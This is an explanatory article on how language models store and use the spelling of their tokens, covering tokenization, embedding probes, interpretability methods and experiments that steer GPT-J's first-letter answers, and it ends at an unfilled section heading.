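# How language models know the spelling and characters of their tokens

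## What a language model is given instead of letters

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Before any text reaches the network, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into tokens. Each token has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the network receives only these numbers, not the letters.

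A token's number doesn't indicate its letters, but language models can often spell their tokens, name a token's first letter, or keep track of how many characters are in a line of text so far. They have also famously miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Interpretability researchers, who study what a neural network computes between its input and its output, try to find out where a model stores its knowledge of spelling, how the model acquires it in training, and why the model so often fails to use it in its answers.

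### How a tokenizer cuts text

A common way to build a vocabulary is byte pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to split words into smaller units in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The algorithm starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It splits every word in a training text into characters and marks the end of each word. It then counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs, merges the most common pair into a new symbol throughout the text, and repeats. Each merge adds one entry, so the final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.

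"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" illustrates byte-pair encoding with a text of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The algorithm joins "r" to the end-of-word mark, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the "r" that ends a word. To tokenize the unseen word "lower", the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the same merges, which produces "low" and "er". Common words therefore tend to stay whole while rare ones are split, and frequency alone determines where the splits occur.

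GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, numbered from 0 to 50,256. The string " mayonnaise", with its leading space, is not in this vocabulary, so GPT-3 receives it as the three token IDs 743, 6415 and 786 (Watkins, 2023, *The “spelling miracle”*). The word's letters, including its double n, cannot be calculated from these numbers alone.

How a word is split also depends on details that human readers hardly notice. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so a word in the middle of a sentence and the same word after a quotation mark are different strings. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) lists the effect on "dictionary" in the GPT vocabulary, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists it for "strawberry" in GPT-4's. In the table, ␣ marks a space.

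| Text | Tokens | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| ␣dictionary | ␣dictionary | a space in front, as in running text |
| dictionary | d + ictionary | no space |
| ␣dictionaries | ␣diction + aries | plural |
| dicionary | d + icion + ary | no space, one letter missing |
| strawberry | str + aw + berry | no space |
| Strawberry | Str + aw + berry | capital |
| 'strawberry | 's + tr + aw + berry | quotation mark in front |
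| 'STRAWBERRY | 'S + TR + AW + B + ERRY | quotation mark and capitals |

The quotation mark is the worst of these because it shares a token with the "s", so the first letter of the word is no longer the first character of any token. A typing error can do as much damage. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, includes "doctro" for "doctor" among its test cases. It found that such errors most affect vocabularies made up mostly of whole words, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

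These cases are common. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, found that cl100k, the vocabulary GPT-4 uses, stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as single tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each (with or without a leading space, and in lower case, capitalized or in all capitals). More important for spelling, 5,178 words in cl100k have one form that is a single token and another that is split into two or more. For example, " together" is one token, but "together" without the space is split into "to" and "gether".

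### From token ID to embedding

The network uses an ID only as a row number. It has a table, the embedding matrix W_E, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and ID 743 selects row 743. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in later computation. In the small models that Land and Meister trained, each embedding has 768 numbers. Training adjusts the rows to improve the model's predictions. The size of the ID has no effect, so having adjacent IDs doesn't make tokens 743 and 744 more alike.

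The tokens "the", "The" and " the" therefore begin training with separate, unrelated rows. The model estimates each row from that form's own occurrences, and the rarer form of a common word can occur as seldom as a rare string. Anything the rows come to have in common, including information about spelling, is a result of training.

### Learning to spell from numbers alone

Watkins offers a thought experiment to show how odd it is that language models can spell. A person has unlimited time and a vast collection of English text that GPT-3's tokenizer has converted to numbers. They know English and what spelling is. They also know that 26 of the 50,257 numbers stand for the capital letters A to Z and one more for the hyphen, but not which ones. Given 9891, without being told that it stands for " cheese", they must spell the word by producing 34, 12, 39, 12, 36, 12, 36, 12, 50, 12, 36, which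 stands for C-H-E-E-S-E.

GPT-3 did this correctly for roughly 85% of the tokens Watkins tried, even though it started with less knowledge than the person in the room, having no English and no notion of a letter. The IDs of the capital letters run in alphabetical order (C is 34, E is 36, H is 39, S is 50), and an observant prisoner might well use that order as a clue. The network can't, because an ID only picks out a row.

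Watkins reports a comment by Joseph Bloom, who thought it plausible that the training objective rewards spelling, in which case the ability to spell should not have seemed unlikely beforehand. That seems right. Such a reward would explain why spelling helps a model, but it leaves open how the model gets the letters out of the numbers.

### Storage, read-out and use

A model that knows how *cheese* is spelled can't necessarily count the e's in it, and much of the confusion about letter tasks comes from treating these as the same ability. Three claims need separate evidence: that the model stores the spelling, so that someone with access to its vectors could recover it; that the model can write out the letters when a prompt asks for them; and that the model uses the spelling in tasks that depend on letters without asking for them one by one.

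Rabe and colleagues trained models that received the letters of each token as input but still could not reverse a word. Each token's vector was the average of an ordinary embedding and a sum of learned vectors for the token's first 16 bytes, each adjusted for its position in the token. In plain English text, a byte is a character. Their largest model of this kind counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, against 12.6% for an ordinary model of equal size. On reversing a word, both scored zero out of 100, typically writing the word forwards ("wheat" where the answer was "taehw"). These models are tiny, with well under a billion parameters outside the embedding table, and larger ones may do better. There is similar evidence from other models, though. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which models were fragile when they had to insert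 or reorder characters but fairly robust at recognising whether one string contains another.

The tasks themselves also ask for different amounts of knowledge. Take " cheese" again:

- First letter: C.
- Nth letter: the third is E.
- Letter presence: there is an H in it, wherever that may be.
- Letter count: there are three E's.
- Length: six characters, or seven with the space.
- Spelling out: C, H, E, E, S, E, in that order, as separate outputs.

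A vector that recorded only the set {C, E, H, S} would pass every test of letter presence but fail most other tests of spelling. Watkins makes this point about Kaushal and Mahowald's experiments, which test only letter presence. Some of GPT-3's misspellings fit this point. When asked to spell " Thrones", the model wrote T-H-O-R-N-E-S, which has the right letters in the wrong order. When a word spans several tokens, a model also needs the lengths of the earlier tokens to find a letter by its position. Without them, it cannot tell which token contains the sixth letter of " mayonnaise".

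### Layers, heads and the residual stream

The models here are mostly transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it in terms of a running vector, the residual stream, of which there is one at each token position. It starts out as the token's embedding, and every layer adds to it twice. Leaving out some normalisation steps:

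x_mid = x_(l−1) + attention output

x_l = x_mid + MLP output

Here x_(l−1) is the vector that arrives from the previous layer, and x_l is the vector that layer l passes on. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares that position with itself and all earlier ones and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then writes a weighted sum of their vectors, after a learned linear transformation, into the stream. Heads are the only parts that carry information from one token to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary,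 and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

This layout limits where a model can hold information about a word's letters. The embedding row of token 9891 can hold what the model has learned about its spelling, or the MLPs of the early layers can add it, since both work from that single token. The letters of " mayonnaise" are spread across three positions. Attention heads can't read from later positions, so the position of 743 never receives anything from 6415 or 786, and the model can't combine the letters of the whole word before the last token.

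### Probes, F1 and controls

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, w·x + b, and outputs yes when the result is above a threshold. Its weights w form a direction in the model's vector space, such as one along which tokens containing a K score high. An MLP probe replaces the sum with a small non-linear network. It can find patterns that no single direction captures, but it can also more easily learn the task by itself.

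Kaushal and Mahowald trained one MLP probe for each letter of the alphabet, using token embeddings as input. Half of the tokens in each set contained the probe's letter. They also kept all forms of a word together, in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe trained on "stock" couldn't get "stocks" right just because the two are similar.

They report their results as F1 scores, and so does much of the literature on spelling. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P (of the tokens the probe marked as containing the letter, the share that do) and recall R (of the tokens that contain it, the share the probe marked):

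F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 60 tokens contain a "y", and the probe predicts a "y" in 40 tokens and is right about 30 of them. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6, or 60 on Kaushal and Mahowald's scale of 0 to 100. On their balanced sets, guessing gives an F1 of about 50.

A probe's score means little without a control, in which the same probe is trained on something that cannot hold the answer. Kaushal and Mahowald replaced the model's embeddings with random vectors. In one of their side experiments, the probe had to judge whether one token's string occurs inside another's, as "ome" does in "some". With random vectors it still reached an F1 of 70. Short strings like "en" occur inside others far more often than strings like "emies", and a probe can learn that from the labels alone. With the embeddings of GPT-J, an openly available GPT-type model, the probe reached 87,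 so only the 17-point difference is evidence about GPT-J. Another type of control keeps the real vectors and randomises the labels.

Even a probe with a high score and a good control is evidence only about what information the vectors store. Ferrando and colleagues stress that it establishes a correlation between vectors and labels, and that the model may never use the information the probe found.

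### Activation patching and the logit lens

Researchers test whether a vector affects a model's answer by changing it. In activation patching, they replace the vector with one from another run of the model and see whether the output changes. For example, one might ask a model for the first letter of " cheese" and, in a separate run, for the first letter of " table". One would then repeat the " cheese" run, but replace the residual stream at the word's position in one layer with the corresponding vector from the " table" run. If the answer changes from C to T, the vector in that layer carries information the model uses to answer.

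It carries everything else about " table" as well, of course. A narrower version replaces only the part of the vector that lies along one direction u of length 1:

patched x = x − (x·u)u + (x′·u)u

where x′ comes from the other run. With a first-letter direction for u, the patch should change the letter and leave the furniture out of it. Ferrando and colleagues warn that later parts of a network sometimes make up for a change further back, so a patch without effect is weak evidence that the vector was idle. Overwriting vectors with zeros or noise brings the opposite trouble, since it can push a model into states it never reaches on real text.

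The logit lens asks what the model would predict if it stopped early. It takes the residual stream after layer l and applies the unembedding matrix at once, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

probabilities at layer l = softmax(x_l W_U)

When a model is spelling " cheese" and has written C, the lens could show at which layer H becomes the top prediction. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two open model families. The paper also found that the lens's output is hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because a model may represent the same feature differently from layer to layer. The lens may therefore miss a letter that is present at layer 10 in another form.

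### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe finds a direction for a property that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder works without a list of properties. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here b is a constant vector, each d_i is a learned direction, and f_i is its strength in the sum, which is zero or positive. A direction together with its strength is called a latent. There are more latents than x has dimensions. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so nearly all the f_i are zero for any one token.

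In 2023 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies the same approach to the residual stream and to the outputs of heads and MLPs. For spelling, the ideal would be a latent that is active on every token beginning with S and on no others. Latents roughly like this exist, but they can fail to activate on particular S-words because a more specific latent represents their direction instead, a failure known as feature absorption.

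## How much of a token's spelling can be read from its embedding

A token has the same spelling and the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the embedding is the obvious first place to look for its letters. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) concluded that language models learn the characters of their tokens "to a surprising extent", while *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) has a section titled "Embeddings do not Know Characters". These conclusions sound opposite, but the two papers trained their embedding probes on different tasks.

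Because every token has a different embedding, a large enough probe can memorise the spelling of every token in its training data. Researchers therefore score a probe only on tokens left out of its training data. A good score then means that some regular relation between embeddings and letters carries over to new tokens.

### Writing out the whole token

Itzhak and Levy set the hardest task. Their probe, SpellingBee, is a small transformer that writes one character at a time, and its only information about the token is the embedding, which stands first in its input. For the token "cats", with embedding e, training raises the product

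P(c | e) × P(a | e, c) × P(t | e, c, a) × P(s | e, c, a, t)

In the test, SpellingBee receives the embedding of an unseen token and writes the most probable character at each step.

Itzhak and Levy ran SpellingBee on two sizes of RoBERTa, the medium-sized GPT-2, and AraBERT, an Arabic model. For each model, they drew 1,000 test tokens at random, trained on 32,000 others, and averaged the results over ten such draws. Because related tokens such as "dog" and "dogs" would leak answers from the training data to the test, they added two filters. For each test token, the similarity filter removes the 20 tokens with the closest embeddings from the training data. The lemma filter does the same and also removes any token that shares a dictionary form with a test token. The table gives the percentage of test tokens that SpellingBee spelled without error.

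| Training data | RoBERTa-Base | RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2 Medium | AraBERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.3 | 31.8 | 32.9 | 40.9 |
| Similarity filter | 15.7 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 21.9 |
| Lemma filter | 15.7 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| Random vectors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given random vectors as a control, SpellingBee never spelled a token correctly. The filters cut scores roughly in half, so a good part of the unfiltered result comes from near neighbours. The drop was larger on whole words, where the similarity filter lowered RoBERTa-Base's score from 43.0% to 9.6%.

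Many of the failures are near misses. With the lemma filter, SpellingBee wrote "Redd" for "Reed", "breach" for "break" and "Cravital" for "Catholic". For "CLOSE" it wrote "DEFIC", which has the right length and capitals but mostly the wrong letters. Itzhak and Levy also measured partial success with chrF, which scores the overlap in short runs of characters from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 35.2 under the strictest filter, compared with 7.0 for random vectors.

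The 17% score is hard to judge without knowing how SpellingBee scores when the letters are certainly available. CharacterBERT builds each word's vector from its characters, yet SpellingBee spelled only 28.2% of its words, and 12.9% with the filters. Itzhak and Levy also trained embeddings specifically to be spelled, and a newly trained SpellingBee reached 93.5% on those. So the probe can read spelling stored in a convenient form but misses much of the spelling stored in other forms, which makes a low score weak evidence that the letters are absent.

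SpellingBee was most accurate on short tokens. Without a filter, it spelled most tokens of two to four characters correctly, while with the similarity filter it spelled hardly any tokens of six or more characters correctly. It was also more accurate on tokens that were frequent in RoBERTa's training text. Frequent tokens tend to be short, and Itzhak and Levy could not tell whether length or frequency mattered more.

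### Which letters a token contains

Detecting a single letter is much easier. For the letter probes described earlier, Kaushal and Mahowald reported an average F1 of 93.7 for GPT-J, 86.4 for RoBERTa, 84.3 for GPT-2 and 78.5 for BERT, an older model of the same type as RoBERTa. The same probes scored between 47 and 52 on random vectors. GloVe, which has no transformer layers and gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, reached 67.6, well above chance.

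Kaushal and Mahowald's average F1 of 93.7 for GPT-J is probably too high. According to *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, their published averages hold only for the letter z. Their own breakdown by letter supports this. They give GPT-J an F1 between 83 and 86 on U, A, O and E, so the other 22 letters would have to average above 95 to produce 93.7, yet they describe the five easiest letters, J, W, X, Q and Z, only as "over 93". The same paper that questioned the averages repeated the test over the whole alphabet and found an accuracy of 88.0% for GPT-J, 79.4% for GPT-2 and 69.1% for BERT. These scores are lower, but the models rank in the same order.

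The repeat also showed that a probe can gain a few points of accuracy by answering yes whenever an embedding looks like that of a long token, because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. The random-vector control can't detect this shortcut, because random vectors contain no information about length. When tokens with and without the letter were matched for length, accuracy fell to 84.0% for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1% for BERT, but most of the letter signal remained.

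Kaushal and Mahowald also broke down GPT-J's results in several ways:

- **Position.** The probes detected a letter in 95.2% of the tokens that begin with it and in 94.5% of those where it comes second. The decline after that is slow, and detection was still above chance ten or more characters in. Letters that deep occur only in long tokens, though, so the length shortcut may account for some of this.
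- **Token length.** Short tokens were easier. The length-matched test found the same in a small GPT-type model trained for the purpose: accuracy was 80.4% on tokens of up to three characters and 62.3% on those of seven or more, which make up 43% of its vocabulary.
- **Frequency.** Rarer tokens were slightly easier, if anything, but the trend was marginal (p = 0.05). SpellingBee's results ran the other way.
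- **Letter.** Rare consonants were easiest and vowels hardest.

The probe for "y" was most confident about the tokens "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically". Three of these are adverbs and the other is the ending of one, so the probe may partly be detecting adverbs. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this with probes given only grammatical features, which performed far worse than probes given GPT-J's embeddings.

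The result also holds for scripts other than Latin. On Multilingual BART, the probes reached an F1 of 81.4 for Cyrillic, 81.0 for English letters, 78.6 for Devanagari and 76.4 for Arabic, compared with 39 to 52 for the controls. Kaushal and Mahowald could not keep all forms of a word in the same split in this experiment, so related forms in the training data may have raised the scores. The Arabic score also varied a lot between splits, with a standard deviation of 10.5.

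### Which letter stands where

Hiraoka and Inui asked for more than letter presence: their probes had to name the letter at a given position. For each position N from 1 to 5 they trained a separate MLP, f_N, which turns the embedding v of a token into 26 scores, one per letter:

P(letter N is c) = softmax(f_N(v))_c

The researchers used four open models of about seven billion parameters each: LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B. From each vocabulary they kept only tokens that start a word and consist of at least five lower-case letters. This left 19,724 tokens for LLaMA3 and 6,130 for Amber. They trained on nine tenths of these and tested on the rest, then repeated this with a different tenth held out until every token had been tested.

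For LLaMA3, Gemma and Qwen, the probe identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, far above chance with 26 possible answers. Its accuracy fell with each later letter. The models did much better than the probe when Hiraoka and Inui gave them three worked examples and asked them to spell the same tokens. All four got over 94% of first letters and over 70% of fifth letters right, and their lead over the probe grew at later letters. Hiraoka and Inui concluded that models take the first letter from the embedding and rely on later layers for the rest.

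Amber was the exception, scoring much lower even on the first letter. Hiraoka and Inui inferred that its embeddings hold little or no information about letters. They ruled out the small number of training tokens as the cause, because a probe trained on equally few tokens worked reasonably well on Amber's middle layers. But they took the middle-layer vectors while the model was spelling, when the next letter may be easier to read, so the small training set could still be part of the cause. Amber's probe was trained on about 5,500 tokens, compared with about 43,000 for Gemma's, and SpellingBee improved steadily as its training set grew.

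An earlier study, *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens* (2024), found that the order of letters is hard to recover. Hiraoka and Okazaki trained MLP probes to identify the letter at each of the first ten positions in a token and at each of the last ten, counting from the back. On LLaMA2-7B's embeddings, average accuracy was 51% from the front and 42% from the back, compared with 21% and 19% on the older Word2Vec embeddings. The probes did well on the first and last three letters and poorly in between. The final two letters were slightly easier than the first two, which they attribute to grammatical endings such as "-ly".

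On whole words, a probe on the output of CANINE, a model that reads characters directly, named 84% of letters correctly, counting from the front, compared with 55% for LLaMA2-7B. Since the probe made errors even on a model that reads characters, 84% is a fairer ceiling than 100%.

### Length and substrings

Hiraoka and Okazaki also trained probes to predict how many characters a token has. The typical error was about 0.6 characters for LLaMA2-7B's embeddings, about 1.2 for BERT's and about 3 for Word2Vec's. Rounding the LLaMA2-7B predictions gave an F1 of 75, but the F1 was only 61 for LLaMA2-7B-chat, a further-trained version of the same model. It isn't clear from this experiment whether the extra training disturbed the vectors or the probe happened to train less well.

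Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found much less in *Character Information in Language Models*, a later study of 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put each word into a sentence that contains no question about it, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence," and trained linear probes on the vectors at the word's own tokens. As a baseline for each probe, they used the best score from simple predictors that use only features of the word, such as its length or its set of letters. On word length, the probes did no better than a predictor that uses the set of letters. That baseline is hard to beat, because a word with seven different letters has at least seven characters. The probes were also linear, while Hiraoka and Okazaki's were not, and many of the words may have spanned several tokens. Both results can be right if length is in the embedding in a form that a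 linear probe can't use.

The scores for substring detection are the least trustworthy, though they make it look like the easiest task. Hiraoka and Okazaki's probe scored above 97% for every model, including 99.7% for Word2Vec, which did poorly on every other task. They ran no control with random vectors. They also tested on all pairs of strings, almost none of which contain a true substring. Their weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, so a probe that always answered no would also score close to 100%. Kaushal and Mahowald's 17-point lead over random vectors is better evidence, because they matched each true substring with a false one of the same length.

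### Why the conclusions differ

The main probes compare as follows.

| Study | The probe must give | Probe | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and Levy | every character, in order | small transformer | random sample of the vocabulary | GPT-2: 33% fully correct, 17% with filters |
| Kaushal and Mahowald | whether one letter occurs | MLP | all alphabetic tokens | GPT-J: F1 93.7 as published, 88% accuracy when repeated |
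| Hiraoka and Okazaki | the letter at positions 1 to 10 | MLP | whole vocabulary | LLaMA2-7B: 51% on average |
| Hiraoka and Inui | the letter at positions 1 to 5 | MLP | lower-case tokens of five or more letters | over 80% for the first letter in three of four models, then falling |
| Acharya and colleagues | the first, last or most frequent letter | linear | common words of three to nine letters | above the floor in all 16 models |

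Much of the disagreement comes from whether results are scored by letter or by whole token. If errors are independent, a probe that gets each letter right 80% of the time will spell a seven-letter token in full only 21% of the time, so SpellingBee's modest scores are compatible with embeddings that hold a fair amount of information about each letter. Similarly, a probe that predicts whether each letter is present with 88% accuracy would get all 26 answers for a token right only about 4% of the time. On these numbers, even GPT-J's embeddings do not let a probe list a token's letters reliably, let alone put them in order.

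The choice of tokens also affects the scores. Hiraoka and Inui left out tokens under five letters, which probably made their test harder, since SpellingBee and the letter-presence probes did best on short tokens. But their split made the test easier because it did not keep related tokens apart, so "libert" could be in the training data and "liberty" in the test data. Related words share their first letters more often than their other letters, so filters like Itzhak and Levy's would probably have lowered Hiraoka and Inui's scores, including the 80%.

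Studies also disagree about whether a linear probe can read spelling from embeddings. Hiraoka and Inui used MLPs because, they report, a linear classifier could not extract letters from the embeddings. But *Linear Encoding of Character-Level Information in GPT-J* describes linear probes that detect letter presence in GPT-J, and Acharya and colleagues could read the first, last and most frequent letter of a word linearly in every model they tried. About 70% of the signal above their baseline was already in the embedding. The share was 73% for the last letter and 53 to 56% for the first.

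This doesn't quite contradict Hiraoka and Inui. Acharya and colleagues kept the test words out of the training data, but not the tokens that make them up. If a test word ends in the token "ing", some training words may have ended in it too, and the probe would then only need to recognise "ing" to predict that the last letter is g. They acknowledge this and note that splitting the data by token would settle how much of the signal is spelling.

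Acharya and colleagues also found that the signal at the word's own tokens does not grow reliably with model size. In Kaushal and Mahowald's test, however, GPT-J, with six billion parameters, clearly beat GPT-2, with 124 million. The smallest model Acharya and colleagues tested has 600 million parameters, so most of the growth may happen below that size. The two tests also have different floors, and nobody has run both on the same models.

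A token's embedding holds partial information about which letters the token contains, with more about the letters near its start and end. No probe has recovered the full spelling of most long tokens from their embeddings.

### What a model does with it

Like any probe results, these don't show that a model uses the information, and Acharya and colleagues ran no interventions to test whether it does. A probe also learns from thousands of labelled examples, which the model never receives in a prompt.

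Hiraoka and Okazaki compared the probe's answers with the model's. They gave LLaMA2-7B-chat the beginning of a sentence, "The number of characters in" a given word "is", and took whichever number from 1 to 20 the model rated most likely. The model's F1 was 21, while a probe on its output vectors for whole words scored 46. LLaMA2-7B, without the chat training, scored 3.5, and its probe scored 52. The models were tested on the 1,000 most frequent words, an easier list than the probes had. A model that isn't trained to answer questions may continue the sentence in some other way, so the 3.5 is partly a failure to take the task as intended. That explanation is weaker for the chat model, which was trained to answer questions.

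A probe can also understate what a model can do. When prompted with examples, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of Hiraoka and Inui's tokens without error, far more than any probe recovered from embeddings. A probe must find a rule that works on tokens it has never seen, whereas the model's later layers were trained on the whole vocabulary and could have memorised spellings token by token. The embedding would then only need to identify the token.

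Itzhak and Levy tested whether adding spelling information to a model's embeddings before training would help it predict hidden words. They trained two copies of RoBERTa-Large on English Wikipedia for about 16,000 steps, one starting from random embeddings and the other from embeddings that already encoded each token's spelling. After the first 1,000 steps, the two copies' losses on held-out text never differed by more than 0.01. Itzhak and Levy suggest that a model quickly learns as much spelling as it needs from ordinary text. However, they compared the copies only on predicting hidden words, so they could have missed an advantage on letter tasks.

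## Directions for the first letter, and what happens when they are removed

In a LessWrong post, Watkins and Bloom tested whether GPT-J uses the letter information in its embeddings. They trained linear probes on the embeddings, treated each probe's weights as a direction, and moved embeddings along those directions to see whether GPT-J would name a different first letter.

### Linear probes for letters

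Watkins and Bloom first trained 26 linear probes for letter presence, one per letter, with almost no tuning. The probes' F1 scores were close to those of Kaushal and Mahowald's MLP probes, and higher on J, X, Q and Z.

That is suspicious, because an MLP can do anything a linear probe can. Watkins and Bloom think overfitting may explain it. They scored their probes on all 46,893 GPT-J tokens that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space, including the tokens they had trained on, so the scores don't measure how well the probes would do on new tokens. Watkins and Bloom cared more about whether GPT-J uses the directions the probes had found.

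To test that, they needed a letter task that GPT-J could do in a single output. It answered yes to nearly every question about whether a token contains a given letter, so they switched to first letters. They trained 26 new linear probes, one for each letter, to detect whether a token begins with that letter, ignoring capitals and leading spaces, and these scored higher still.

### From probe to direction

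The probe for P outputs yes when w·e + b is above zero, where e is a token's embedding. Its weights w are a vector in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional embedding space. Dividing w by its length gives the unit vector p̂, which is the first-letter direction for P.

Watkins and Bloom measured how well an embedding lines up with a direction by cosine similarity:

cos(e, p̂) = (e·p̂) / |e|

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To predict a token's first letter, they computed its cosine similarity with all 26 directions and chose the letter with the highest value. This rule doesn't use the thresholds b.

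The rule gave the right letter for about 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens, where guessing would give about 4%. Watkins and Bloom also prompted GPT-J with two worked examples (" heaven" begins with "H", " same" begins with "S") and a third token to complete. It was right for about 96.7% of a sample of more than 20,000 tokens. The comparison favours the rule, since the probes were trained on many of these tokens. Still, when Watkins and Bloom ranked all the tokens by cosine similarity with the S direction, the first 2,132 all began with S, about half of the 4,266 that do.

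The similarities are tiny. A typical embedding points slightly towards the direction for its first letter and slightly away from the others. For most tokens, the first letter is the only one with a positive similarity, and the token's later letters often rank high among the rest.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the embedding of " peace" has length 2, about the average for GPT-J. Its cosine similarity is 0.05 with the direction for P, −0.01 with E, −0.02 with both A and C, and lower with the other 22 letters. The rule predicts P as the first letter because P has the highest similarity.

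The rule and the prompted model have similar accuracy, which led Watkins and Bloom to suspect that GPT-J computes something like the rule. But the two mostly failed on different tokens, which is weak evidence against this.

### Removing the direction

Watkins and Bloom first removed the part of each embedding that lies along its first letter's direction:

e′ = e − (e·p̂)p̂

This is an orthogonal projection. For " peace", e·p̂ is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, so the new embedding is e − 0.10p̂. Its dot product with p̂ is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, so it is at right angles to the P direction. They then replaced the original embedding in the prompt with the altered one and asked for the first letter again.

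After the projection, GPT-J still named the correct first letter for about 94.5% of more than 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, compared with about 96.7% with intact embeddings. Half of its wrong answers after the projection were the token's second letter.

If GPT-J used the probes' yes/no rule, the projection would have made it reject the correct letter every time. All 26 probes have a negative b, probably because only a minority of tokens begin with any given letter. After the projection, the P probe's output for " peace" is 0 + b, which is negative, so the probe classifies the token as not starting with P.

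The projection harms the largest-cosine rule much less. The value for P drops to 0, but E is still at about −0.01 and every other letter is lower, so P still ranks first. The correct first letter still ranked first for 74.4% of all tokens. A value of zero is relatively high because most tokens that don't begin with P have a negative similarity with the P direction.

For the other 25.6%, the top prediction changed to a different letter. About two thirds of these new predictions were another letter of the same token, most often the second. The rule makes the same kind of error as GPT-J, but nearly five times as often.

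### Pushing past zero

Since zero was not low enough, Watkins and Bloom subtracted more, using a scaling factor k:

e′ = e − k(e·p̂)p̂

The component along p̂ becomes (1 − k)(e·p̂). With k = 0 the embedding is unchanged, and k = 1 gives the projection. With k = 2 the component changes sign, so the embedding is reflected across the boundary and keeps its length. For " peace", k = 2 gives a similarity of −0.05 with P, which is below the −0.01 with E, so the rule now predicts E. At k = 5 the similarity with P is about −0.20.

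| k | Largest-cosine rule wrong | GPT-J wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 (projection) | 25.6% | 5.5% |
| 2 (reflection) | 97.5% | 25.2% |

At k = 5 the rule was right for only 0.5% of tokens, far below chance. GPT-J kept giving the correct letter for longer. Watkins and Bloom ran 1,052 tokens through the prompt with values of k up to 29, and the k at which the answer changed varied widely. GPT-J switched from H to A for " hatred" at k = 2, from N to E for " neg" at k = 5 and from C to R for " car" only at k = 17. For " contact" it answered C at every value tested.

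When GPT-J first gave a wrong letter, it chose the token's second letter in about 42% of cases, the third in 24% and the fourth in 11%. Only 14% of these answers were letters that don't occur in the token. If a token has five distinct letters besides its first, a random replacement would be one of them only one time in five. So GPT-J's new answer usually came from the spelling of the same token.

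The rule broke down at an average k of 1.137, while GPT-J typically needed a k about four times as large. Watkins and Bloom conclude that the similarities are a major factor in how GPT-J finds first letters but that other mechanisms must contribute. They see resistant tokens like " contact" as further evidence of this. But the distance an embedding moves is k times its original component along the direction, so a token with a small component hardly moves even when k is large. Some of these tokens may have resisted only because their embeddings moved less.

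Later layers could also help GPT-J recover the letter. Projecting out a letter's direction leaves almost all of the embedding unchanged, so the embedding probably still identifies the token. If a later layer has learned that this token begins with C, the model can answer correctly without the C direction.

### Adding a different letter

Watkins and Bloom then tried to make GPT-J name a letter of their choice. They took 100 random tokens and added a small multiple of another letter's probe weights to each embedding, with three randomly chosen letters per token:

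e′ = e + c·w

With c = 0.005, GPT-J answered with the new letter in about 94% of the 300 trials. In the 18 failures it still gave the original letter, and 16 of these involved Q, X, Y or Z. The probes for these letters have the shortest weight vectors, so the same c produces a smaller change. When Watkins and Bloom rescaled all the vectors to the average length of 121.05, the success rate rose to 98%. Adding the rescaled weights for M to the embedding of " peace" would very probably make GPT-J answer M.

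Larger pushes change the letter more often but do more damage to the word's meaning. With the rescaled vectors, c = 0.005 moves an embedding by 0.61, and the word's meaning starts to degrade slightly. A push of 0.30 left definitions intact but almost never changed the letter, while a push of 1.21 changed the letter almost every time but badly damaged the definitions.

### What happens to the word's meaning

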